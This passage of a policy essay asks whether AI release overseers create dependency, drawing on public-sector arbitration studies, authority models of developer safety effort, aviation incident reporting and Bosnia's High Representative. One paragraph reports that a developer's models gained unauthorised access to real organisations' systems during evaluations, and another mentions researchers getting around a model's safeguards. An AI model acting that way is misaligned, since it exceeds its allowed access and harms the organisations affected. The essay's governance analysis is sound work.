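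Buffalo still needed an arbitrator for nearly every contract, and Syracuse and Rochester remained heavy users of arbitration. All three cities had relied heavily on fact-finding before arbitration existed. Kochan and colleagues see a link between this reliance and financial distress, which would suggest a lasting difference between cities rather than a habit that arbitration created.

### Longer histories in Canada

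A habit is easier to distinguish from a permanent trait when the data cover more bargaining rounds for each unit. Campolieti and Riddell (2019), in *Interest Arbitration and the Narcotic Effect*, used contracts from Ontario's police, firefighters and hospitals between 1981 and 2012. Their model accounts for each unit's own lasting tendency to use arbitration, and for the possibility that a unit's first recorded negotiation may already reflect earlier experience. They found a narcotic effect in all three sectors, even though their arbitration rates differed greatly.

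This is probably the best field evidence that the narcotic effect is real. One remaining objection is that the model treats a unit's unmeasured tendencies as fixed. If a combative mayor serves for two rounds and then leaves, the city may go to arbitration twice in a row and then stop, and the model may wrongly attribute that pattern to habit.

Currie and Farber (1992), in *Is Arbitration Addictive?*, also found some evidence, though weak, that past use of arbitration raised later use among British Columbia's teachers. According to Dickinson, McEvoy and Bruner (2021) in *The impact of sleep restriction on interpersonal conflict resolution*, an earlier study of the same teachers by Currie alone had put the increase at 10% or more.

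But temporary events can affect the number of disputes far more than any habit of relying on arbitration. Bolton and Katok describe a jump in the share of British Columbia's school boards in dispute, from about 3% in 1971 to over 60% in 1972. In 1971 the boards and the teachers had agreed to set raises by a formula that tracked private-sector pay. The raises turned out to be generous, the boards refused to use the formula again, and almost every negotiation became bitter. Comparing only those two years would therefore be a poor test of whether arbitration is addictive.

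### Laboratory experiments

In a laboratory, researchers can assign people to arbitration at random, which mostly removes the problem that some cities are more prone to disputes than others. But the participants are students who divide small sums of money for an hour or so, and they don't have to answer to union members or voters.

Currie and Farber found no narcotic effect in their own bargaining experiment. They therefore doubted two popular explanations for the effect, that using arbitration makes it less frightening and that it changes how the parties see each other, because both should also have applied in the laboratory. The weak effect among British Columbia's teachers must have come from something the experiment lacked, perhaps the chance to blame the arbitrator for an unpopular contract.

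Bolton and Katok questioned the definition of dependency. Butler and Ehrenberg had asked whether past impasses raise or lower the chance of a new one. That question makes sense only if experience would have no effect without arbitration, but people who bargain repeatedly tend to get better at it. The right comparison is between how fast they improve with and without an arbitrator.

Bolton and Katok had students divide 100 chips with the same anonymous partner in each of 12 rounds. In 25 pairs, both players got nothing if they failed to agree. In another 25 pairs, if they failed to agree, an arbitrator gave both players the same award, which averaged 45 chips and never exceeded 50, so an equal split was always at least as good as arbitration.

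Without an arbitrator, the dispute rate fell from 18% in the first six rounds to 7% in the last six. With one, it fell from 37% to 22%. Players in both groups learned to settle, but those with an arbitrator learned more slowly, mainly because they moderated their demands less after a dispute. A dispute made the next one less likely, so arbitration had a negative narcotic effect by Butler and Ehrenberg's definition. But the pairs with an arbitrator did worse than they would have without one, so Bolton and Katok's comparison is closer to dependency as defined earlier.

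With 106 more pairs of players, Bolton and Katok introduced the arbitrator only after six rounds, and disputes rose under every kind of arbitrator they tried. When going to arbitration cost each player about 10 chips compared with an equal split, disputes rose from 12% to 22%. When it cost about 5 chips, they rose from 20% to 40%. This fits the contract-zone model.

The results for a biased arbitrator fit the model less well. In the model, a known bias changes the terms of agreements but not how often the parties agree. In the games, the dispute rate reached 44% when the average award was an even split and 67% when it was 65 to 35, although the players could expect the bias from a list of past awards. Most settlements were close to an equal split, so the players the bias worked against may have refused to accept less than what felt fair. An overseer with a known bias may therefore get more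 referrals than the model predicts.

Dickinson and colleagues found the usual narcotic effect. For a week, their 233 participants slept either five to six or eight to nine hours a night. They then bargained in pairs for ten rounds. In the first five rounds, a failure to agree left both with nothing. In the last five, an arbitrator chose one side's final offer at no charge. Disputes were 15 percentage points more common with the arbitrator, and pairs that had failed to agree more often were more likely to need the arbitrator again. Each sleep-restricted member of a pair roughly doubled the effect.

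The main estimates do not give each pair its own baseline, so part of this could arise because some pairs are more quarrelsome than others. That probably doesn't explain all of it, because in the five rounds without an arbitrator, pairs with more past disputes tended to have fewer new ones. The basic effect was statistically significant in some versions of the analysis but not others. The finding about sleep was more robust. Dickinson and colleagues suggest that tired people avoid the effort of negotiating when somebody else will settle the matter, which is close to what Wirtz feared.

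### Arbitration against the right to strike

The evidence for a chilling effect is stronger than the evidence for a narcotic effect. The cleanest test within one state comes from Minnesota, where "essential" public employees could not strike and their unresolved disputes went to arbitration automatically. For other public employees, the employer could refuse arbitration, and the union could then strike.

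Bognanno and Champlin (1981), in *A Quantitative Description and Evaluation of Public Sector Collective Bargaining in Minnesota*, counted what happened after the parties asked for a mediator between 1973 and 1980:

| | Essential employees | Other employees |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for mediation | 650 | 2,875 |
| Ended in arbitration | 29.8% | 6.5% |
| Ended in a strike | 0% | 2.3% |

Essential employees and their employers thus failed to settle in about 30% of cases, compared with 8.8% for the others. Some of this large gap may come from differences between the jobs, and the counts leave out everyone who settled without asking for a mediator. In Ontario, too, bargaining units under compulsory arbitration failed to settle more often than those with a right to strike. The difference held for most of the large unions that negotiated under both kinds of law, so the temperament of particular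 unions is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

Comparisons over time are less convincing. *The Impact of Final Offer Arbitration in Massachusetts* (Lipsky, Barocci and Suojanen, 1977) reports that impasses in police and firefighter bargaining rose from 168 in the three years before the state introduced arbitration in 1974 to 355 in the two and a half years after it, or from 56 a year to 142. But the economy worsened at the same time, and the parties may have wanted to try the new procedure, so Lipsky and colleagues did not attribute the rise to chilling alone. In New York, the switch from fact-finding to arbitration raised the probability of an impasse by 16%, though more of those impasses then ended in mediation.

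Extra help does not always reduce the number of awards, either. Ontario allowed its firefighters to use mediation-arbitration, in which the same person first tries to mediate and then imposes a contract if that fails. Campolieti and Riddell (2020), in *Does Mediation-Arbitration Reduce Arbitration Rates?*, compared the firefighters with the police before and after this change and found that the firefighters' use of arbitration rose relative to that of the police. This is consistent with Farber and Katz's advice that arbitrators should not mediate, but it is evidence from one reform in one province and does not settle the question.

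Much of the chilling effect may arise because arbitration is cheaper than a strike. In laboratory experiments, Farber, Currie and colleagues (1992) found fewer disputes when a dispute cost more money and when its outcome was less certain. Disputes were at least as common when the arbitrator had to choose one side's final offer as when the arbitrator could choose any terms, although the final-offer rule is often proposed as a way to reduce disputes.

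An arbitration procedure may be worth having even if the parties use it too often. *The Impact of Collective Bargaining Legislation on Disputes* compares American state and local government contracts under five kinds of law. Strikes were longest, and the most working days were lost, where the law provided no framework for settling disputes.

### What carries over to AI releases

The finding most likely to apply to AI is that people refer more disputes when referral is easy. If a developer's staff can hand a disagreement to an overseer without delay or embarrassment, they will probably do so more often than they need to. The American studies also suggest that referrals may surge in the first years of a new system and then decline, so a surge soon after an AI overseer starts work would be weak evidence of dependency. Repeated referrals from one developer may also have causes other than dependency,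 such as riskier models or worse internal politics than its competitors have.

Nobody will be able to settle such questions with statistics for a long time. If a past referral raised the chance of another from 40% to 50%, a researcher would need roughly 770 decisions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, even if all developers were otherwise identical. New York had 423 bargaining units repeatedly negotiating similar contracts, but there are few leading AI developers, and each new model differs from the last in ways that matter to the decision.

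A pay arbitrator steps in only after the parties fail to agree, but an AI overseer may also intervene unasked, so a count of its interventions is even harder to interpret. Better evidence would be how often a developer left open a question it could have decided, but public records are unlikely to show that.

AI oversight also differs from pay arbitration in what happens without the third party. When a union and a city have no arbitrator, both are under pressure to agree because a strike or an expired contract hurts them both. When a developer has no overseer, its leadership can end an argument between safety staff and product staff by approving the release. Removing the overseer would therefore take away an excuse for not compromising without adding any pressure to compromise. As a result, laboratory games in which both players get nothing if they fail to agree overstate how well an AI company's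 staff would negotiate on their own.

Pay disputes are also mostly about dividing money between the two sides, so labour economists can reasonably count a high settlement rate as a success. The settlement rate is a poor measure of success for AI releases, because an agreement may leave outsiders in danger.

The largest gap in the evidence is that these studies measure behaviour only while arbitration or fact-finding is still available, not after it is removed. The nearest thing to a test comes from Ontario, where unions that did more of their bargaining under arbitration also had higher strike rates in bargaining where strikes were allowed. These unions may have become less able to settle, or they may have been more militant to begin with.

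## How an override affects a developer's own safety work

Before anyone can bargain over a model's release, they need to know what the model can do and how it fails. The developer does most of the work of finding this out, and may do less or more of it if an overseer can overrule its conclusions.

### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over the decision). A boss who knows little about a proposal will usually approve it, because an alternative she chose without knowing more might be worse. Her subordinate then has real authority without formal authority.

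AI overseers often lack the expertise to judge a developer's proposals. Hatheway (2026) points out in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that most of the researchers capable of evaluating frontier systems work for the companies that build them. An agency might have every legal power it needs and still approve whatever the developer proposes, because it cannot tell which alternative would be safer.

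In Aghion and Tirole's model, applied to a release, the developer and the overseer each investigate the possible release plans, and each learns either everything about them or nothing. The overseer learns everything with probability E and then imposes the plan it likes best, whatever the developer found. If only the developer learns everything, the overseer approves the developer's favourite plan. If neither learns anything, there is no release, because some plans would be disastrous and nobody knows which.

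Suppose the developer's favourite plan is worth 1 to it, and becoming informed with probability e costs it e²/2, so that each extra bit of certainty costs more than the last. The developer's findings affect the outcome only when the overseer is uninformed, which happens with probability 1 − E. A little more effort therefore gains 1 − E and costs e per unit, and the developer stops at

e = 1 − E

The chance that at least one of them is informed is then 1 − (1 − E)(1 − e), or 1 − E(1 − E).

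| Overseer informed (E) | Developer's effort (e) | At least one informed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 84% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 79% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 91% |

A half-informed overseer can leave decisions worse informed than a nearly absent one, because it discourages more investigation than it contributes. (The 100% comes from the simple cost function. Aghion and Tirole assume that complete certainty is never worth its cost.)

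### Whether the loss matters

Who is informed also matters, because the developer's favourite plan may not be the safest. Suppose that, to the overseer, its own favourite plan is worth 1 and the developer's favourite is worth α on average. The overseer's expected payoff is then E + α(1 − E)².

If α is 0.5, the overseer's payoff never falls as E rises. It is 0.5 if the overseer never investigates, 0.63 if it is informed half the time and 0.75 if it is informed 70% of the time. If α is 0.8, the payoffs in those three cases are 0.80, 0.70 and 0.77, and the overseer has to be informed more than three-quarters of the time to do better than if it never investigated. So the loss of effort is a strong objection to closely overseeing a developer whose judgement is mostly sound, but a weak one when the developer wants something very different from what the public needs.

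The overseer also has more reason to investigate when the developer investigates less, which discourages the developer further. Aghion and Tirole assume that the two levels of effort eventually stabilize, but an overseer that meant to investigate only occasionally could still end up doing much of the work.

In the model, the developer's effort returns to 1 as soon as the overseer leaves, so this isn't yet dependency. Real evaluation teams take longer to rebuild. If an overseer that was informed half the time leaves while the developer is still working at 0.5, the share of cases in which at least one of them is informed falls from 75% to 50%.

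Aghion and Tirole conclude that a boss should supervise more people than she has time for, because being overloaded credibly commits her to interfering less. By that reasoning, OpenAI's safety committee might encourage more initiative because its members are part-time. But an overloaded overseer also approves more bad plans, so the argument depends on a high α, the probability that the subordinate's preferred plan is also the overseer's.

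Deadlines have a similar effect. A boss with less time investigates less thoroughly, so a developer that hands a model to its overseer just before launch keeps most of the real authority. Aghion and Tirole note that a subordinate might therefore submit a plan late if the boss would dislike it, although the lateness could itself make the boss suspicious.

### The assumptions behind the result

The fall in effort depends on the overseer imposing its preferred plan whenever it is informed, even when little is at stake. Aghion and Tirole also describe "contingent delegation", in which the boss can stop a project already under way but loses a lot by doing so. She therefore intervenes only when the project would seriously harm her.

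Suppose the overseer is informed half the time but overrules an informed developer in only a fifth of those cases, and that the overseer's favourite plan is worth 0.5 to the developer. An informed developer's expected payoff is 0.95, and an uninformed developer's is 0.25. The developer's effort equals the difference, 0.7, and the chance that somebody is informed rises from 75% to 85%. A promise to overrule so rarely is hard to keep, because an informed overseer will be tempted to improve on the developer's plan every time. Aghion and Tirole think a patient boss with many subordinates can build a reputation for restraint. An AI overseer deals with only a handful of developers, so it has fewer chances to build one.

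Another assumption of the model is that a developer releases nothing if it knows nothing about the risks. A company under commercial pressure may well release an AI system without investigating its risks, especially if the harm would fall on other people. Such a company has little reason to investigate without an overseer, and an override can lead it to investigate more.

Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with monitoring, where everybody knows in advance what counts as wrong, such as cheating on taxes, and more checking makes people behave better. Suppose the overseer checks a release with probability E and blocks it if the developer lacks adequate safety evidence, but otherwise leaves the developer's plan alone. The developer always gets its release, worth 1, if it has the evidence. If it doesn't, it gets the release only when nobody checks, which has probability 1 − E. The evidence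 is therefore worth E to the developer, and with the same costs as before it chooses e = E. If the overseer checks 70% of the time, the developer's effort is 0.7, compared with 0.3 if the overseer imposes its own plan 70% of the time.

An override can reduce some of a developer's testing and increase other testing. A developer has its own reasons to test whether a model is reliable enough to sell, but it may stop if an overseer will decide that anyway. It has much weaker reasons to test whether the model could help somebody attack a power grid, so if the overseer demands evidence, the developer is likely to do work that nobody would otherwise have done.

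### The shadow of hierarchy

Political scientists use the term "shadow of hierarchy" for a related mechanism, in which an industry regulates itself because it expects the government to intervene if it doesn't. Héritier and Eckert (2008), in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, studied European environmental policy, where officials often rely on companies' technical expertise. They found that the threat of legislation made companies willing to regulate themselves.

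A credible threat of legislation is not always enough to make self-regulation work. Meyer studied intermodal transport, in which the same freight travels by more than one means, such as rail and road. Self-regulation failed there even though the European Commission's threat to legislate was very credible and public authorities had a good deal of control over how the industry made its own rules.

The industry's incentives suggest further conditions for self-regulation. Suppose legislation would cost each of six developers 100, and serious self-regulation would cost each of them 10. If all six take part, the chance of legislation falls from 60% to 20%, which saves each developer an expected 40. But if each contributes equally to that fall, one developer's participation cuts the chance by less than 7 points, so the developer spends 10 to save itself less than 7. Each would therefore prefer to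 leave self-regulation to the other five. And if the government will legislate regardless, self-regulation gains them nothing.

An override aimed at one developer avoids part of this problem, because a careless developer risks having its own release blocked and cannot rely on other developers' care to prevent that. The threat still encourages safety work only if the developer believes that good work will protect its release. If the overseer blocks careful and careless developers alike, the threat gives neither a reason to be careful.

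An overseer's scrutiny may affect a developer's safety work more than the severity of its threats. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that regulators' scrutiny did more than their threats to make companies keep their promises to police themselves, according to Ruvinsky's summary in *Virtue or Else*. One expert Ruvinsky quotes, however, maintains that large penalties do improve compliance. For an AI overseer, their finding suggests hiring more evaluators before seeking harsher powers.

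Self-regulation has expanded in AI as well. In September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord followed both a government order against one developer and a series of embarrassing incidents, so it is hard to say how much the threat of intervention contributed.

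### What developers tell the overseer

An overseer usually needs the developer's help to become informed, and the developer may not want to give it. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a developer subject to an override gains from informing the overseer only if the overseer's favourite plan is worth more to it than a fraction e of its own favourite, where e is the chance that the developer would itself have been informed. This threshold is 80% at E = 0.2 and 30% at E = 0.7. The developer that has investigated most thoroughly therefore has the most to lose by sharing what it found.

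In the basic model, a developer that faces no override always gains from a better-informed adviser, because the developer can ignore the advice. This is an argument for keeping some testing bodies purely advisory. However, Aghion and Tirole find that an override can encourage communication when the two sides want much the same thing and sharing information takes effort.

People who work on AI governance expect the same reluctance. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) predicts that developers may hold back stress test results that point to weak safeguards. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) thought companies may have strong reasons to suppress information about risks if they lack legal protection. After the Fable 5 order, the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, warned that companies may stop sharing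 information with the Commerce Department's testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), if their disclosures can trigger enforcement.

Existing promises leave developers plenty of discretion over what safety information they share. Google DeepMind's safety framework says the company will "aim to share" information with governments when a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave half marks to the company's commitments on sharing test results, partly because the company can choose what the information contains.

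### Protected reporting

Aviation has the best evidence on how enforcement affects disclosure. In 1997 a freedom of information law forced Denmark's aviation authority to reveal the contents of safety reports. By the next year, reports had fallen to half their 1996 level, according to Christensen (2007), in *Learning from Incidents*. In the Netherlands, air traffic controllers' reports fell by 50% after prosecutors took three controllers to court over a near-collision at Schiphol airport in 1998, Moxon reported for FlightGlobal. Reports fell even though the court, which found the three partly to blame, did not punish them.

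In 2001, Denmark made it illegal to fail to report an aviation safety problem or to disclose a report, and barred prosecutors from using a report against the person who filed it. *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) records a rise of more than 75% in flight reports over the first two years. Some of the rise probably came from making reports compulsory. And if reporting had stayed at its 1998 level until the law changed, a 75% rise would not quite have restored it to its 1996 level. But Dekker and Laursen found that reporting systems that became confidential all received far more reports, and that reports dropped sharply or stopped where courts threatened to expose contributors.

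Copying this for AI would be difficult. NASA ASRS's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* recommends eventually making reports anonymous, but there are so few leading developers that a description of an incident would often identify the company. More importantly, a regulator can promise not to punish a pilot who reports a runway hazard and still fix the runway. An AI overseer can promise not to fine a developer, but it can't sensibly promise to allow a release after learning that the model is dangerous. If the developer mainly fears losing the release, immunity from penalties won't make it much more candid.

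Protection may work better for individual employees. Denmark's law shields the person who reports, and an engineer who notices a flaw usually has less to lose from a delayed launch than the company does. The overseer could guarantee the engineer confidentiality and still act on the information.

The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces some penalties for companies that find and report their own violations. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) explains that the policy excludes repeated violations and any that may cause serious harm, and critics object that it contains no enforceable promise. A similar exclusion for AI would leave developers unprotected when they make the reports an overseer most needs.

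### Triggers that do not depend on volunteers

The Atlantic Council's remedy is to set thresholds for government review that do not depend on what companies volunteer. However, it also wants the Commerce Department to have a written finding from CAISI before restricting a model. That would make anything a developer shows CAISI matter more, so the remedy works only if CAISI can get evidence without relying on developers to volunteer it.

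Compulsory reporting may not be enough, because a company can report only what it knows. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) makes this point about transparency in general, and an override adds a reason not to find out. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of a flaw that would get its release blocked, and the overseer would find the flaw on its own one time in five. A developer that runs a conclusive test and must report the result faces a 30% chance of a block, while one that skips the test faces a 6% chance. The developer may still test in order to fix the flaw early or avoid being sued, but the reporting rule gives it an incentive not to. Requiring the test as well as the report removes that incentive, at least for dangers the overseer has thought of.

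Outside researchers can look for the others. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates called for a safe harbour, or legal protection, for independent people who test AI models in the public interest. According to the California report, these testers still need access to the model and the developer's permission. Outside findings can trigger an override. The Fable 5 order, for example, followed reports that researchers at Amazon had got around the model's safeguards.

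Evaluators who work inside the company see more. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes an arrangement in which they keep editorial control of their report, while the developer has a limited time to correct errors and request redactions. The developer could remove sensitive information but not findings that were merely unfavourable. The agreement might also let the developer block publication of the findings, provided the public learns that an assessment took place. This could persuade a nervous company to admit evaluators, but an overseer could not rely on the findings unless it had a separate right to see them.

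### How developers responded in 2025 and 2026

There is little evidence on how government review has changed developers' behaviour, and most of it concerns releases, not safety work. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that by May 2026 all five major US developers had agreed to let CAISI test models before release, and that CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined a day after reports that the White House was considering mandatory review. The timing fits the shadow of hierarchy, in which the threat of regulation leads companies to cooperate voluntarily, but negotiations had presumably started earlier. The number of government assessments doesn't show whether the companies' own testing grew or shrank.

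In June the US government asked OpenAI to launch GPT-5.6 to a short list of trusted partners first, and OpenAI changed its release plans in response. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, told staff that officials would approve access customer by customer during the preview. If officials choose the customers, OpenAI has less reason to work out for itself who can safely have access, though nobody has shown that it did less of this work.

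US government review may have led AI developers to share less with the UK government. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that in September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK's AI Security Institute until US authorities had tested them. The institute had typically tested models before release. If the report is right, the developers lost an independent check because an overseer asked to test first.

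A competitor, more than a regulator, prompted the best example of a developer searching hard for its own failures. After OpenAI disclosed its July breakout, Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 of its own evaluation transcripts. It found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, as Rosenbacke and colleagues recount. In October the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, subpoenaed both companies for documents on safety incidents, among other things, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The aviation evidence suggests that such an investigation could discourage similar searches, but it is too early to tell.

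Government secrecy makes these effects harder to study. In June officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The administration finished a voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it by September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot compare what developers tested before and after the government began to intervene.

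## Bosnia's High Representative: an override used, withheld and revived

Since 1997 a foreign diplomat in Sarajevo, the High Representative, has had the power to impose laws on Bosnia and Herzegovina, annul its institutions' decisions and dismiss its elected officials. Without the High Representative, Bosnia's politicians would have to negotiate, because the constitution lets each of the three main ethnic groups block the others. Unlike the arbitrators in the pay studies, the High Representative held back from using these powers for about fifteen years and then resumed.

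### Dayton and the Bonn powers

The Dayton agreement ended the Bosnian war in 1995 and divided the country into two largely self-governing "entities": Republika Srpska, where most people are Serbs, and the Federation, where most are Bosniaks (Bosnian Muslims) or Croats. The central state above them is weak, and its presidency has three members, one from each group, each with a veto. Two years after the war, the country's leaders still had not agreed on a common passport, currency, flag or car number plate, according to *The EU in Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2010), Szewczyk's paper for the EU Institute for Security Studies.

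At first the High Representative could only coordinate and persuade. In December 1997 the Peace Implementation Council, the group of governments and organisations overseeing the settlement, met in Bonn and endorsed a much larger role. Under the "Bonn powers", the High Representative could take interim measures when the parties failed to agree, and could act against officials who broke the peace agreement. An interim measure was to last only until the Bosnian institutions adopted their own decision (Franić, 2013, *"Bonski sustav" u Bosni i Hercegovini*), so on paper the parties could always negotiate a replacement.

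But the Bonn text also allowed whatever "other measures" the High Representative judged necessary. It set hardly any conditions for when the High Representative could act in place of Bosnia's own authorities. There was no appeal, and the governments on the council's steering board could comment on a decision but not veto it.

### From emergencies to routine

The first decisions under the Bonn powers mostly dealt with specific threats to the peace. Knaus and Martin (2003), in *Travails of the European Raj*, describe how the grounds for using them widened. In 1999 the High Representative, Wolfgang Petritsch, dismissed the mayor of Drvar, a prominent campaigner for the return of refugees, one of the aims of the peace agreement. The official explanation was that an assault and continuing threats had kept the mayor from his daily duties.

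Something similar happened with the courts. In 2000 the High Representative's office set up a review of judges and prosecutors that relied on complaints from the public and required evidence against individuals. In the Federation, 572 complaints in 2002 led to 70 investigations, and the review removed only six people in the whole country. When too little evidence turned up, the office dropped this procedure and made every judge and prosecutor reapply for their job, including judges it had promised life tenure.

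Franić's counts show how often the High Representatives used their powers. The last column gives the decisions that only lifted an earlier dismissal or suspension, which he lists separately from 2005 onward.

| Year | High Representative | Decisions | Lifted an earlier removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Westendorp | 1 | – |
| 1998 | Westendorp | 29 | – |
| 1999 | Westendorp, Petritsch | 100 | – |
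| 2000 | Petritsch | 85 | – |
| 2001 | Petritsch | 49 | – |
| 2002 | Petritsch, Ashdown | 149 | – |
| 2003 | Ashdown | 77 | – |
| 2004 | Ashdown | 158 | – |
| 2005 | Ashdown | 93 | 31 |
| 2006 | Ashdown, Schwarz-Schilling | 57 | 22 |
| 2007 | Schwarz-Schilling, Lajčák | 37 | 2 |
| 2008 | Lajčák | 12 | 1 |
| 2009 | Lajčák, Inzko | 32 | 7 |
| 2010 | Inzko | 10 | 6 |
| 2011 | Inzko | 10 | 1 |

Szewczyk's figures differ in some years (he has 96 decisions for 2003) but peak at the same times. Paddy Ashdown, a former British party leader, made 430 of these decisions in less than four years. That is nine or ten a month, compared with seven or eight under Petritsch, so Ashdown mostly continued a practice he had inherited. The 2004 peak also came partly from a campaign against people suspected of helping fugitives from the war crimes tribunal. Ashdown dismissed 59 officials on a single day that June,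 according to *The Role, Expectations and Challenges of High Representative in Bosnia and Herzegovina* (Beglerović, 2022).

The counts are a rough guide to how much the High Representative decided. They include routine extensions of foreign judges' terms but leave out the dismissal of Drvar's mayor, which the office announced in a press release, and laws that parliament passed under threat. Ashdown told the newly elected parliament in December 2002, "The more you reform, the less I will have to." High Representatives also began having local commissions draft laws, and imposed those parliament did not pass.

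### Fifteen quiet years

Christian Schwarz-Schilling, who had mediated in Bosnia for years, took over in early 2006 and deliberately intervened much less. He intended to step in only to keep the peace or secure cooperation with the war crimes tribunal, and he removed nobody from office. In May 2006 he told parliament that he would not make decisions for people who lacked the courage to make them themselves. A month later the Peace Implementation Council announced that it would close his office within a year.

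Schwarz-Schilling explained his reasons a year into the job, in *Bosnia Run by the Bosnians*. He believed heavy use of the powers would maintain "a damaging culture of dependency" and keep Bosnians from reaching a consensus of their own. He also thought that while foreigners kept stepping in, nobody could tell which institutions worked unaided. And the EU, which Bosnia hoped to join, would accept certain laws only if elected bodies had passed them.

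He reported mixed results. The economy grew, and after the October 2006 election the parties formed coalitions without foreign help. But during the campaign, party leaders returned to some of the least constructive positions he had seen in a decade. He still believed in local responsibility but now thought the transition needed more time and the powers should stay in reserve. In February 2007 the council dropped its plan to close the office that year.

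His successor, Miroslav Lajčák, found that the powers no longer worked as before. In October 2007 he imposed new voting rules to stop ministers from paralysing the state government. Republika Srpska's leaders objected, with Russia's support, and the parties settled only after he issued an "interpretation" that softened his decision. Beglerović considers this the first time that local pressure made a High Representative partly retract a decision. Lajčák left in 2009, saying he did not want to be "the rider on a dead horse".

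Valentin Inzko, who held the post for the next twelve years, imposed eight laws in September 2009, but the government of Republika Srpska refused to publish them. He rarely tried to impose laws after that. Beglerović counts 55 decisions from 2010 to 2022, of which 78% lifted bans on officials and only about a dozen did anything else.

### Schmidt's revival and departure

The quiet ended in July 2021, when Inzko banned genocide denial shortly before leaving office. Bosnian Serb politicians responded by boycotting the state institutions. Christian Schmidt, a German politician, took over in August. The UN Security Council had endorsed his predecessors' appointments, but it did not endorse his because Russia and China objected. Republika Srpska's leaders therefore called him illegitimate from the start.

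Schmidt used the Bonn powers far less often than Ashdown, but on more central matters. He changed the Federation's constitution in 2022 and suspended it in 2023 so that a government could take office. He also annulled laws passed by Republika Srpska's assembly that rejected the authority of Bosnia's Constitutional Court. Milorad Dodik, the entity's president, signed them anyway, and a Bosnian court later convicted him of defying the High Representative. In *The Legacy of Christian Schmidt*, Ilanković (2026) sees the affair as proof that the state could not enforce the High Representative's decisions. That seems a little strong, since Dodik eventually lost the presidency.

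Foreign politics did more than events in Bosnia to end Schmidt's tenure. In October 2025 the US government lifted its sanctions on Dodik. Schmidt announced his resignation in May 2026, after the Trump administration reportedly demanded that he leave. Ilanković suspects a bargain that also involved a gas pipeline, but admits the evidence is circumstantial. Within days an American diplomat told the Security Council that the next High Representative should have far fewer responsibilities.

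In early June the steering board's members could not agree on a successor, according to Xinhua's *International body fails to agree on new BiH High Representative* (2026). The United States wanted an Italian diplomat, while France, Germany and Britain wanted a French one. On 30 June the board appointed Schmidt's deputy, the American Louis Crishock, as a stopgap and set a deadline of 14 July for choosing a permanent successor, according to European Western Balkans' *Louis J. Crishock appointed as the Acting High Representative for BiH* (2026). The board missed that deadline, and Federalna's *Ambasadori UO PIC-a* (2026) reported that Crishock would stay on under the same terms. In December he was still acting High Representative and hoping the talks would succeed, according to N1's *Acting High Representative Louis Crishock urges Bosnia's leaders to tackle reforms*.

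It is not clear how much of the override is left. The analyst Adi Ćerimagić, writing in European Western Balkans (2026), says that Crishock may use executive powers only if somebody threatens past decisions or the Dayton agreement, and then only with the governments' explicit support. Crishock told N1 that he would "fully carry out the mandate". The board's statement fits either reading. If Ćerimagić is right, the High Representative now holds something close to a conditional override.

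### The case that the powers created dependency

Critics of the Bonn powers have made an argument that comes down to four claims:

1. If the parties fail to agree, the High Representative will impose a compromise that their leaders can live with.
2. A leader who agrees to a compromise loses votes, but a leader who has one imposed on him can blame the foreigner.
3. So leaders take extreme positions and leave the compromise to the High Representative.
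4. After years of this, they are less willing or able to settle matters themselves.

Petritsch came close to saying this while he held the powers. He described a "dependency syndrome", in which local parties relied on him for unpopular measures. They could then act like an opposition even while in government, and defend their nationalist goals without compromising.

The best evidence for blame-shifting comes from April 2002. The parties had reached a compromise on constitutional amendments to give all three peoples equal status in both entities, but their leaders did not want to be responsible for carrying it out, so Petritsch imposed it.

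Some parties even asked for the override. In November 2000 an election brought in a coalition of moderate parties with strong foreign backing. Foreign governments had hoped these politicians would make the powers unnecessary, but Knaus and Martin report that key members would form a government only if the High Representative took charge of some of the most controversial social and economic policies. One party demanded in writing that he punish anybody who obstructed change. An official in his office complained in an email that local parties were now trying to use the office against their opponents.

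The claim that every leader could live with the imposed result is weaker. High Representatives spent much of their time building up a central state, which Republika Srpska's leaders did not want. Ashdown himself said that the Serbs wanted to keep their entity, while he wanted them to live in a state. Leaders who expect to lose have little reason to rely on the overseer and more reason to defy it, as Dodik did. The dependency argument therefore fits the moderates of 2000 better than the Serb nationalists.

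There is also little evidence for a lasting loss of ability. Knaus and Martin show parties using an available override, as any sensible politician might. They are more worried about the overseer. In their account, the reason for keeping the powers shifted from paramilitaries to nationalist parties and then to corruption and bad tax collection. Ashdown later conceded part of this, writing that the international community had itself come to depend on the powers as a shortcut around the slow work of persuasion.

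Knaus and Martin accepted emergency powers in principle, but wanted them limited to concrete circumstances that anyone could check, with somebody other than the High Representative enforcing the limits. In 2005 the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, proposed that independent legal experts scrutinise dismissals. The Office of the High Representative (OHR) welcomed the report but stressed its statement that the OHR's powers had been essential. Szewczyk, who considers most of the decisions legitimate, would keep the powers for protecting peace, democracy and human rights, but require a formal hearing before each decision.

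### What happened when the powers lay idle

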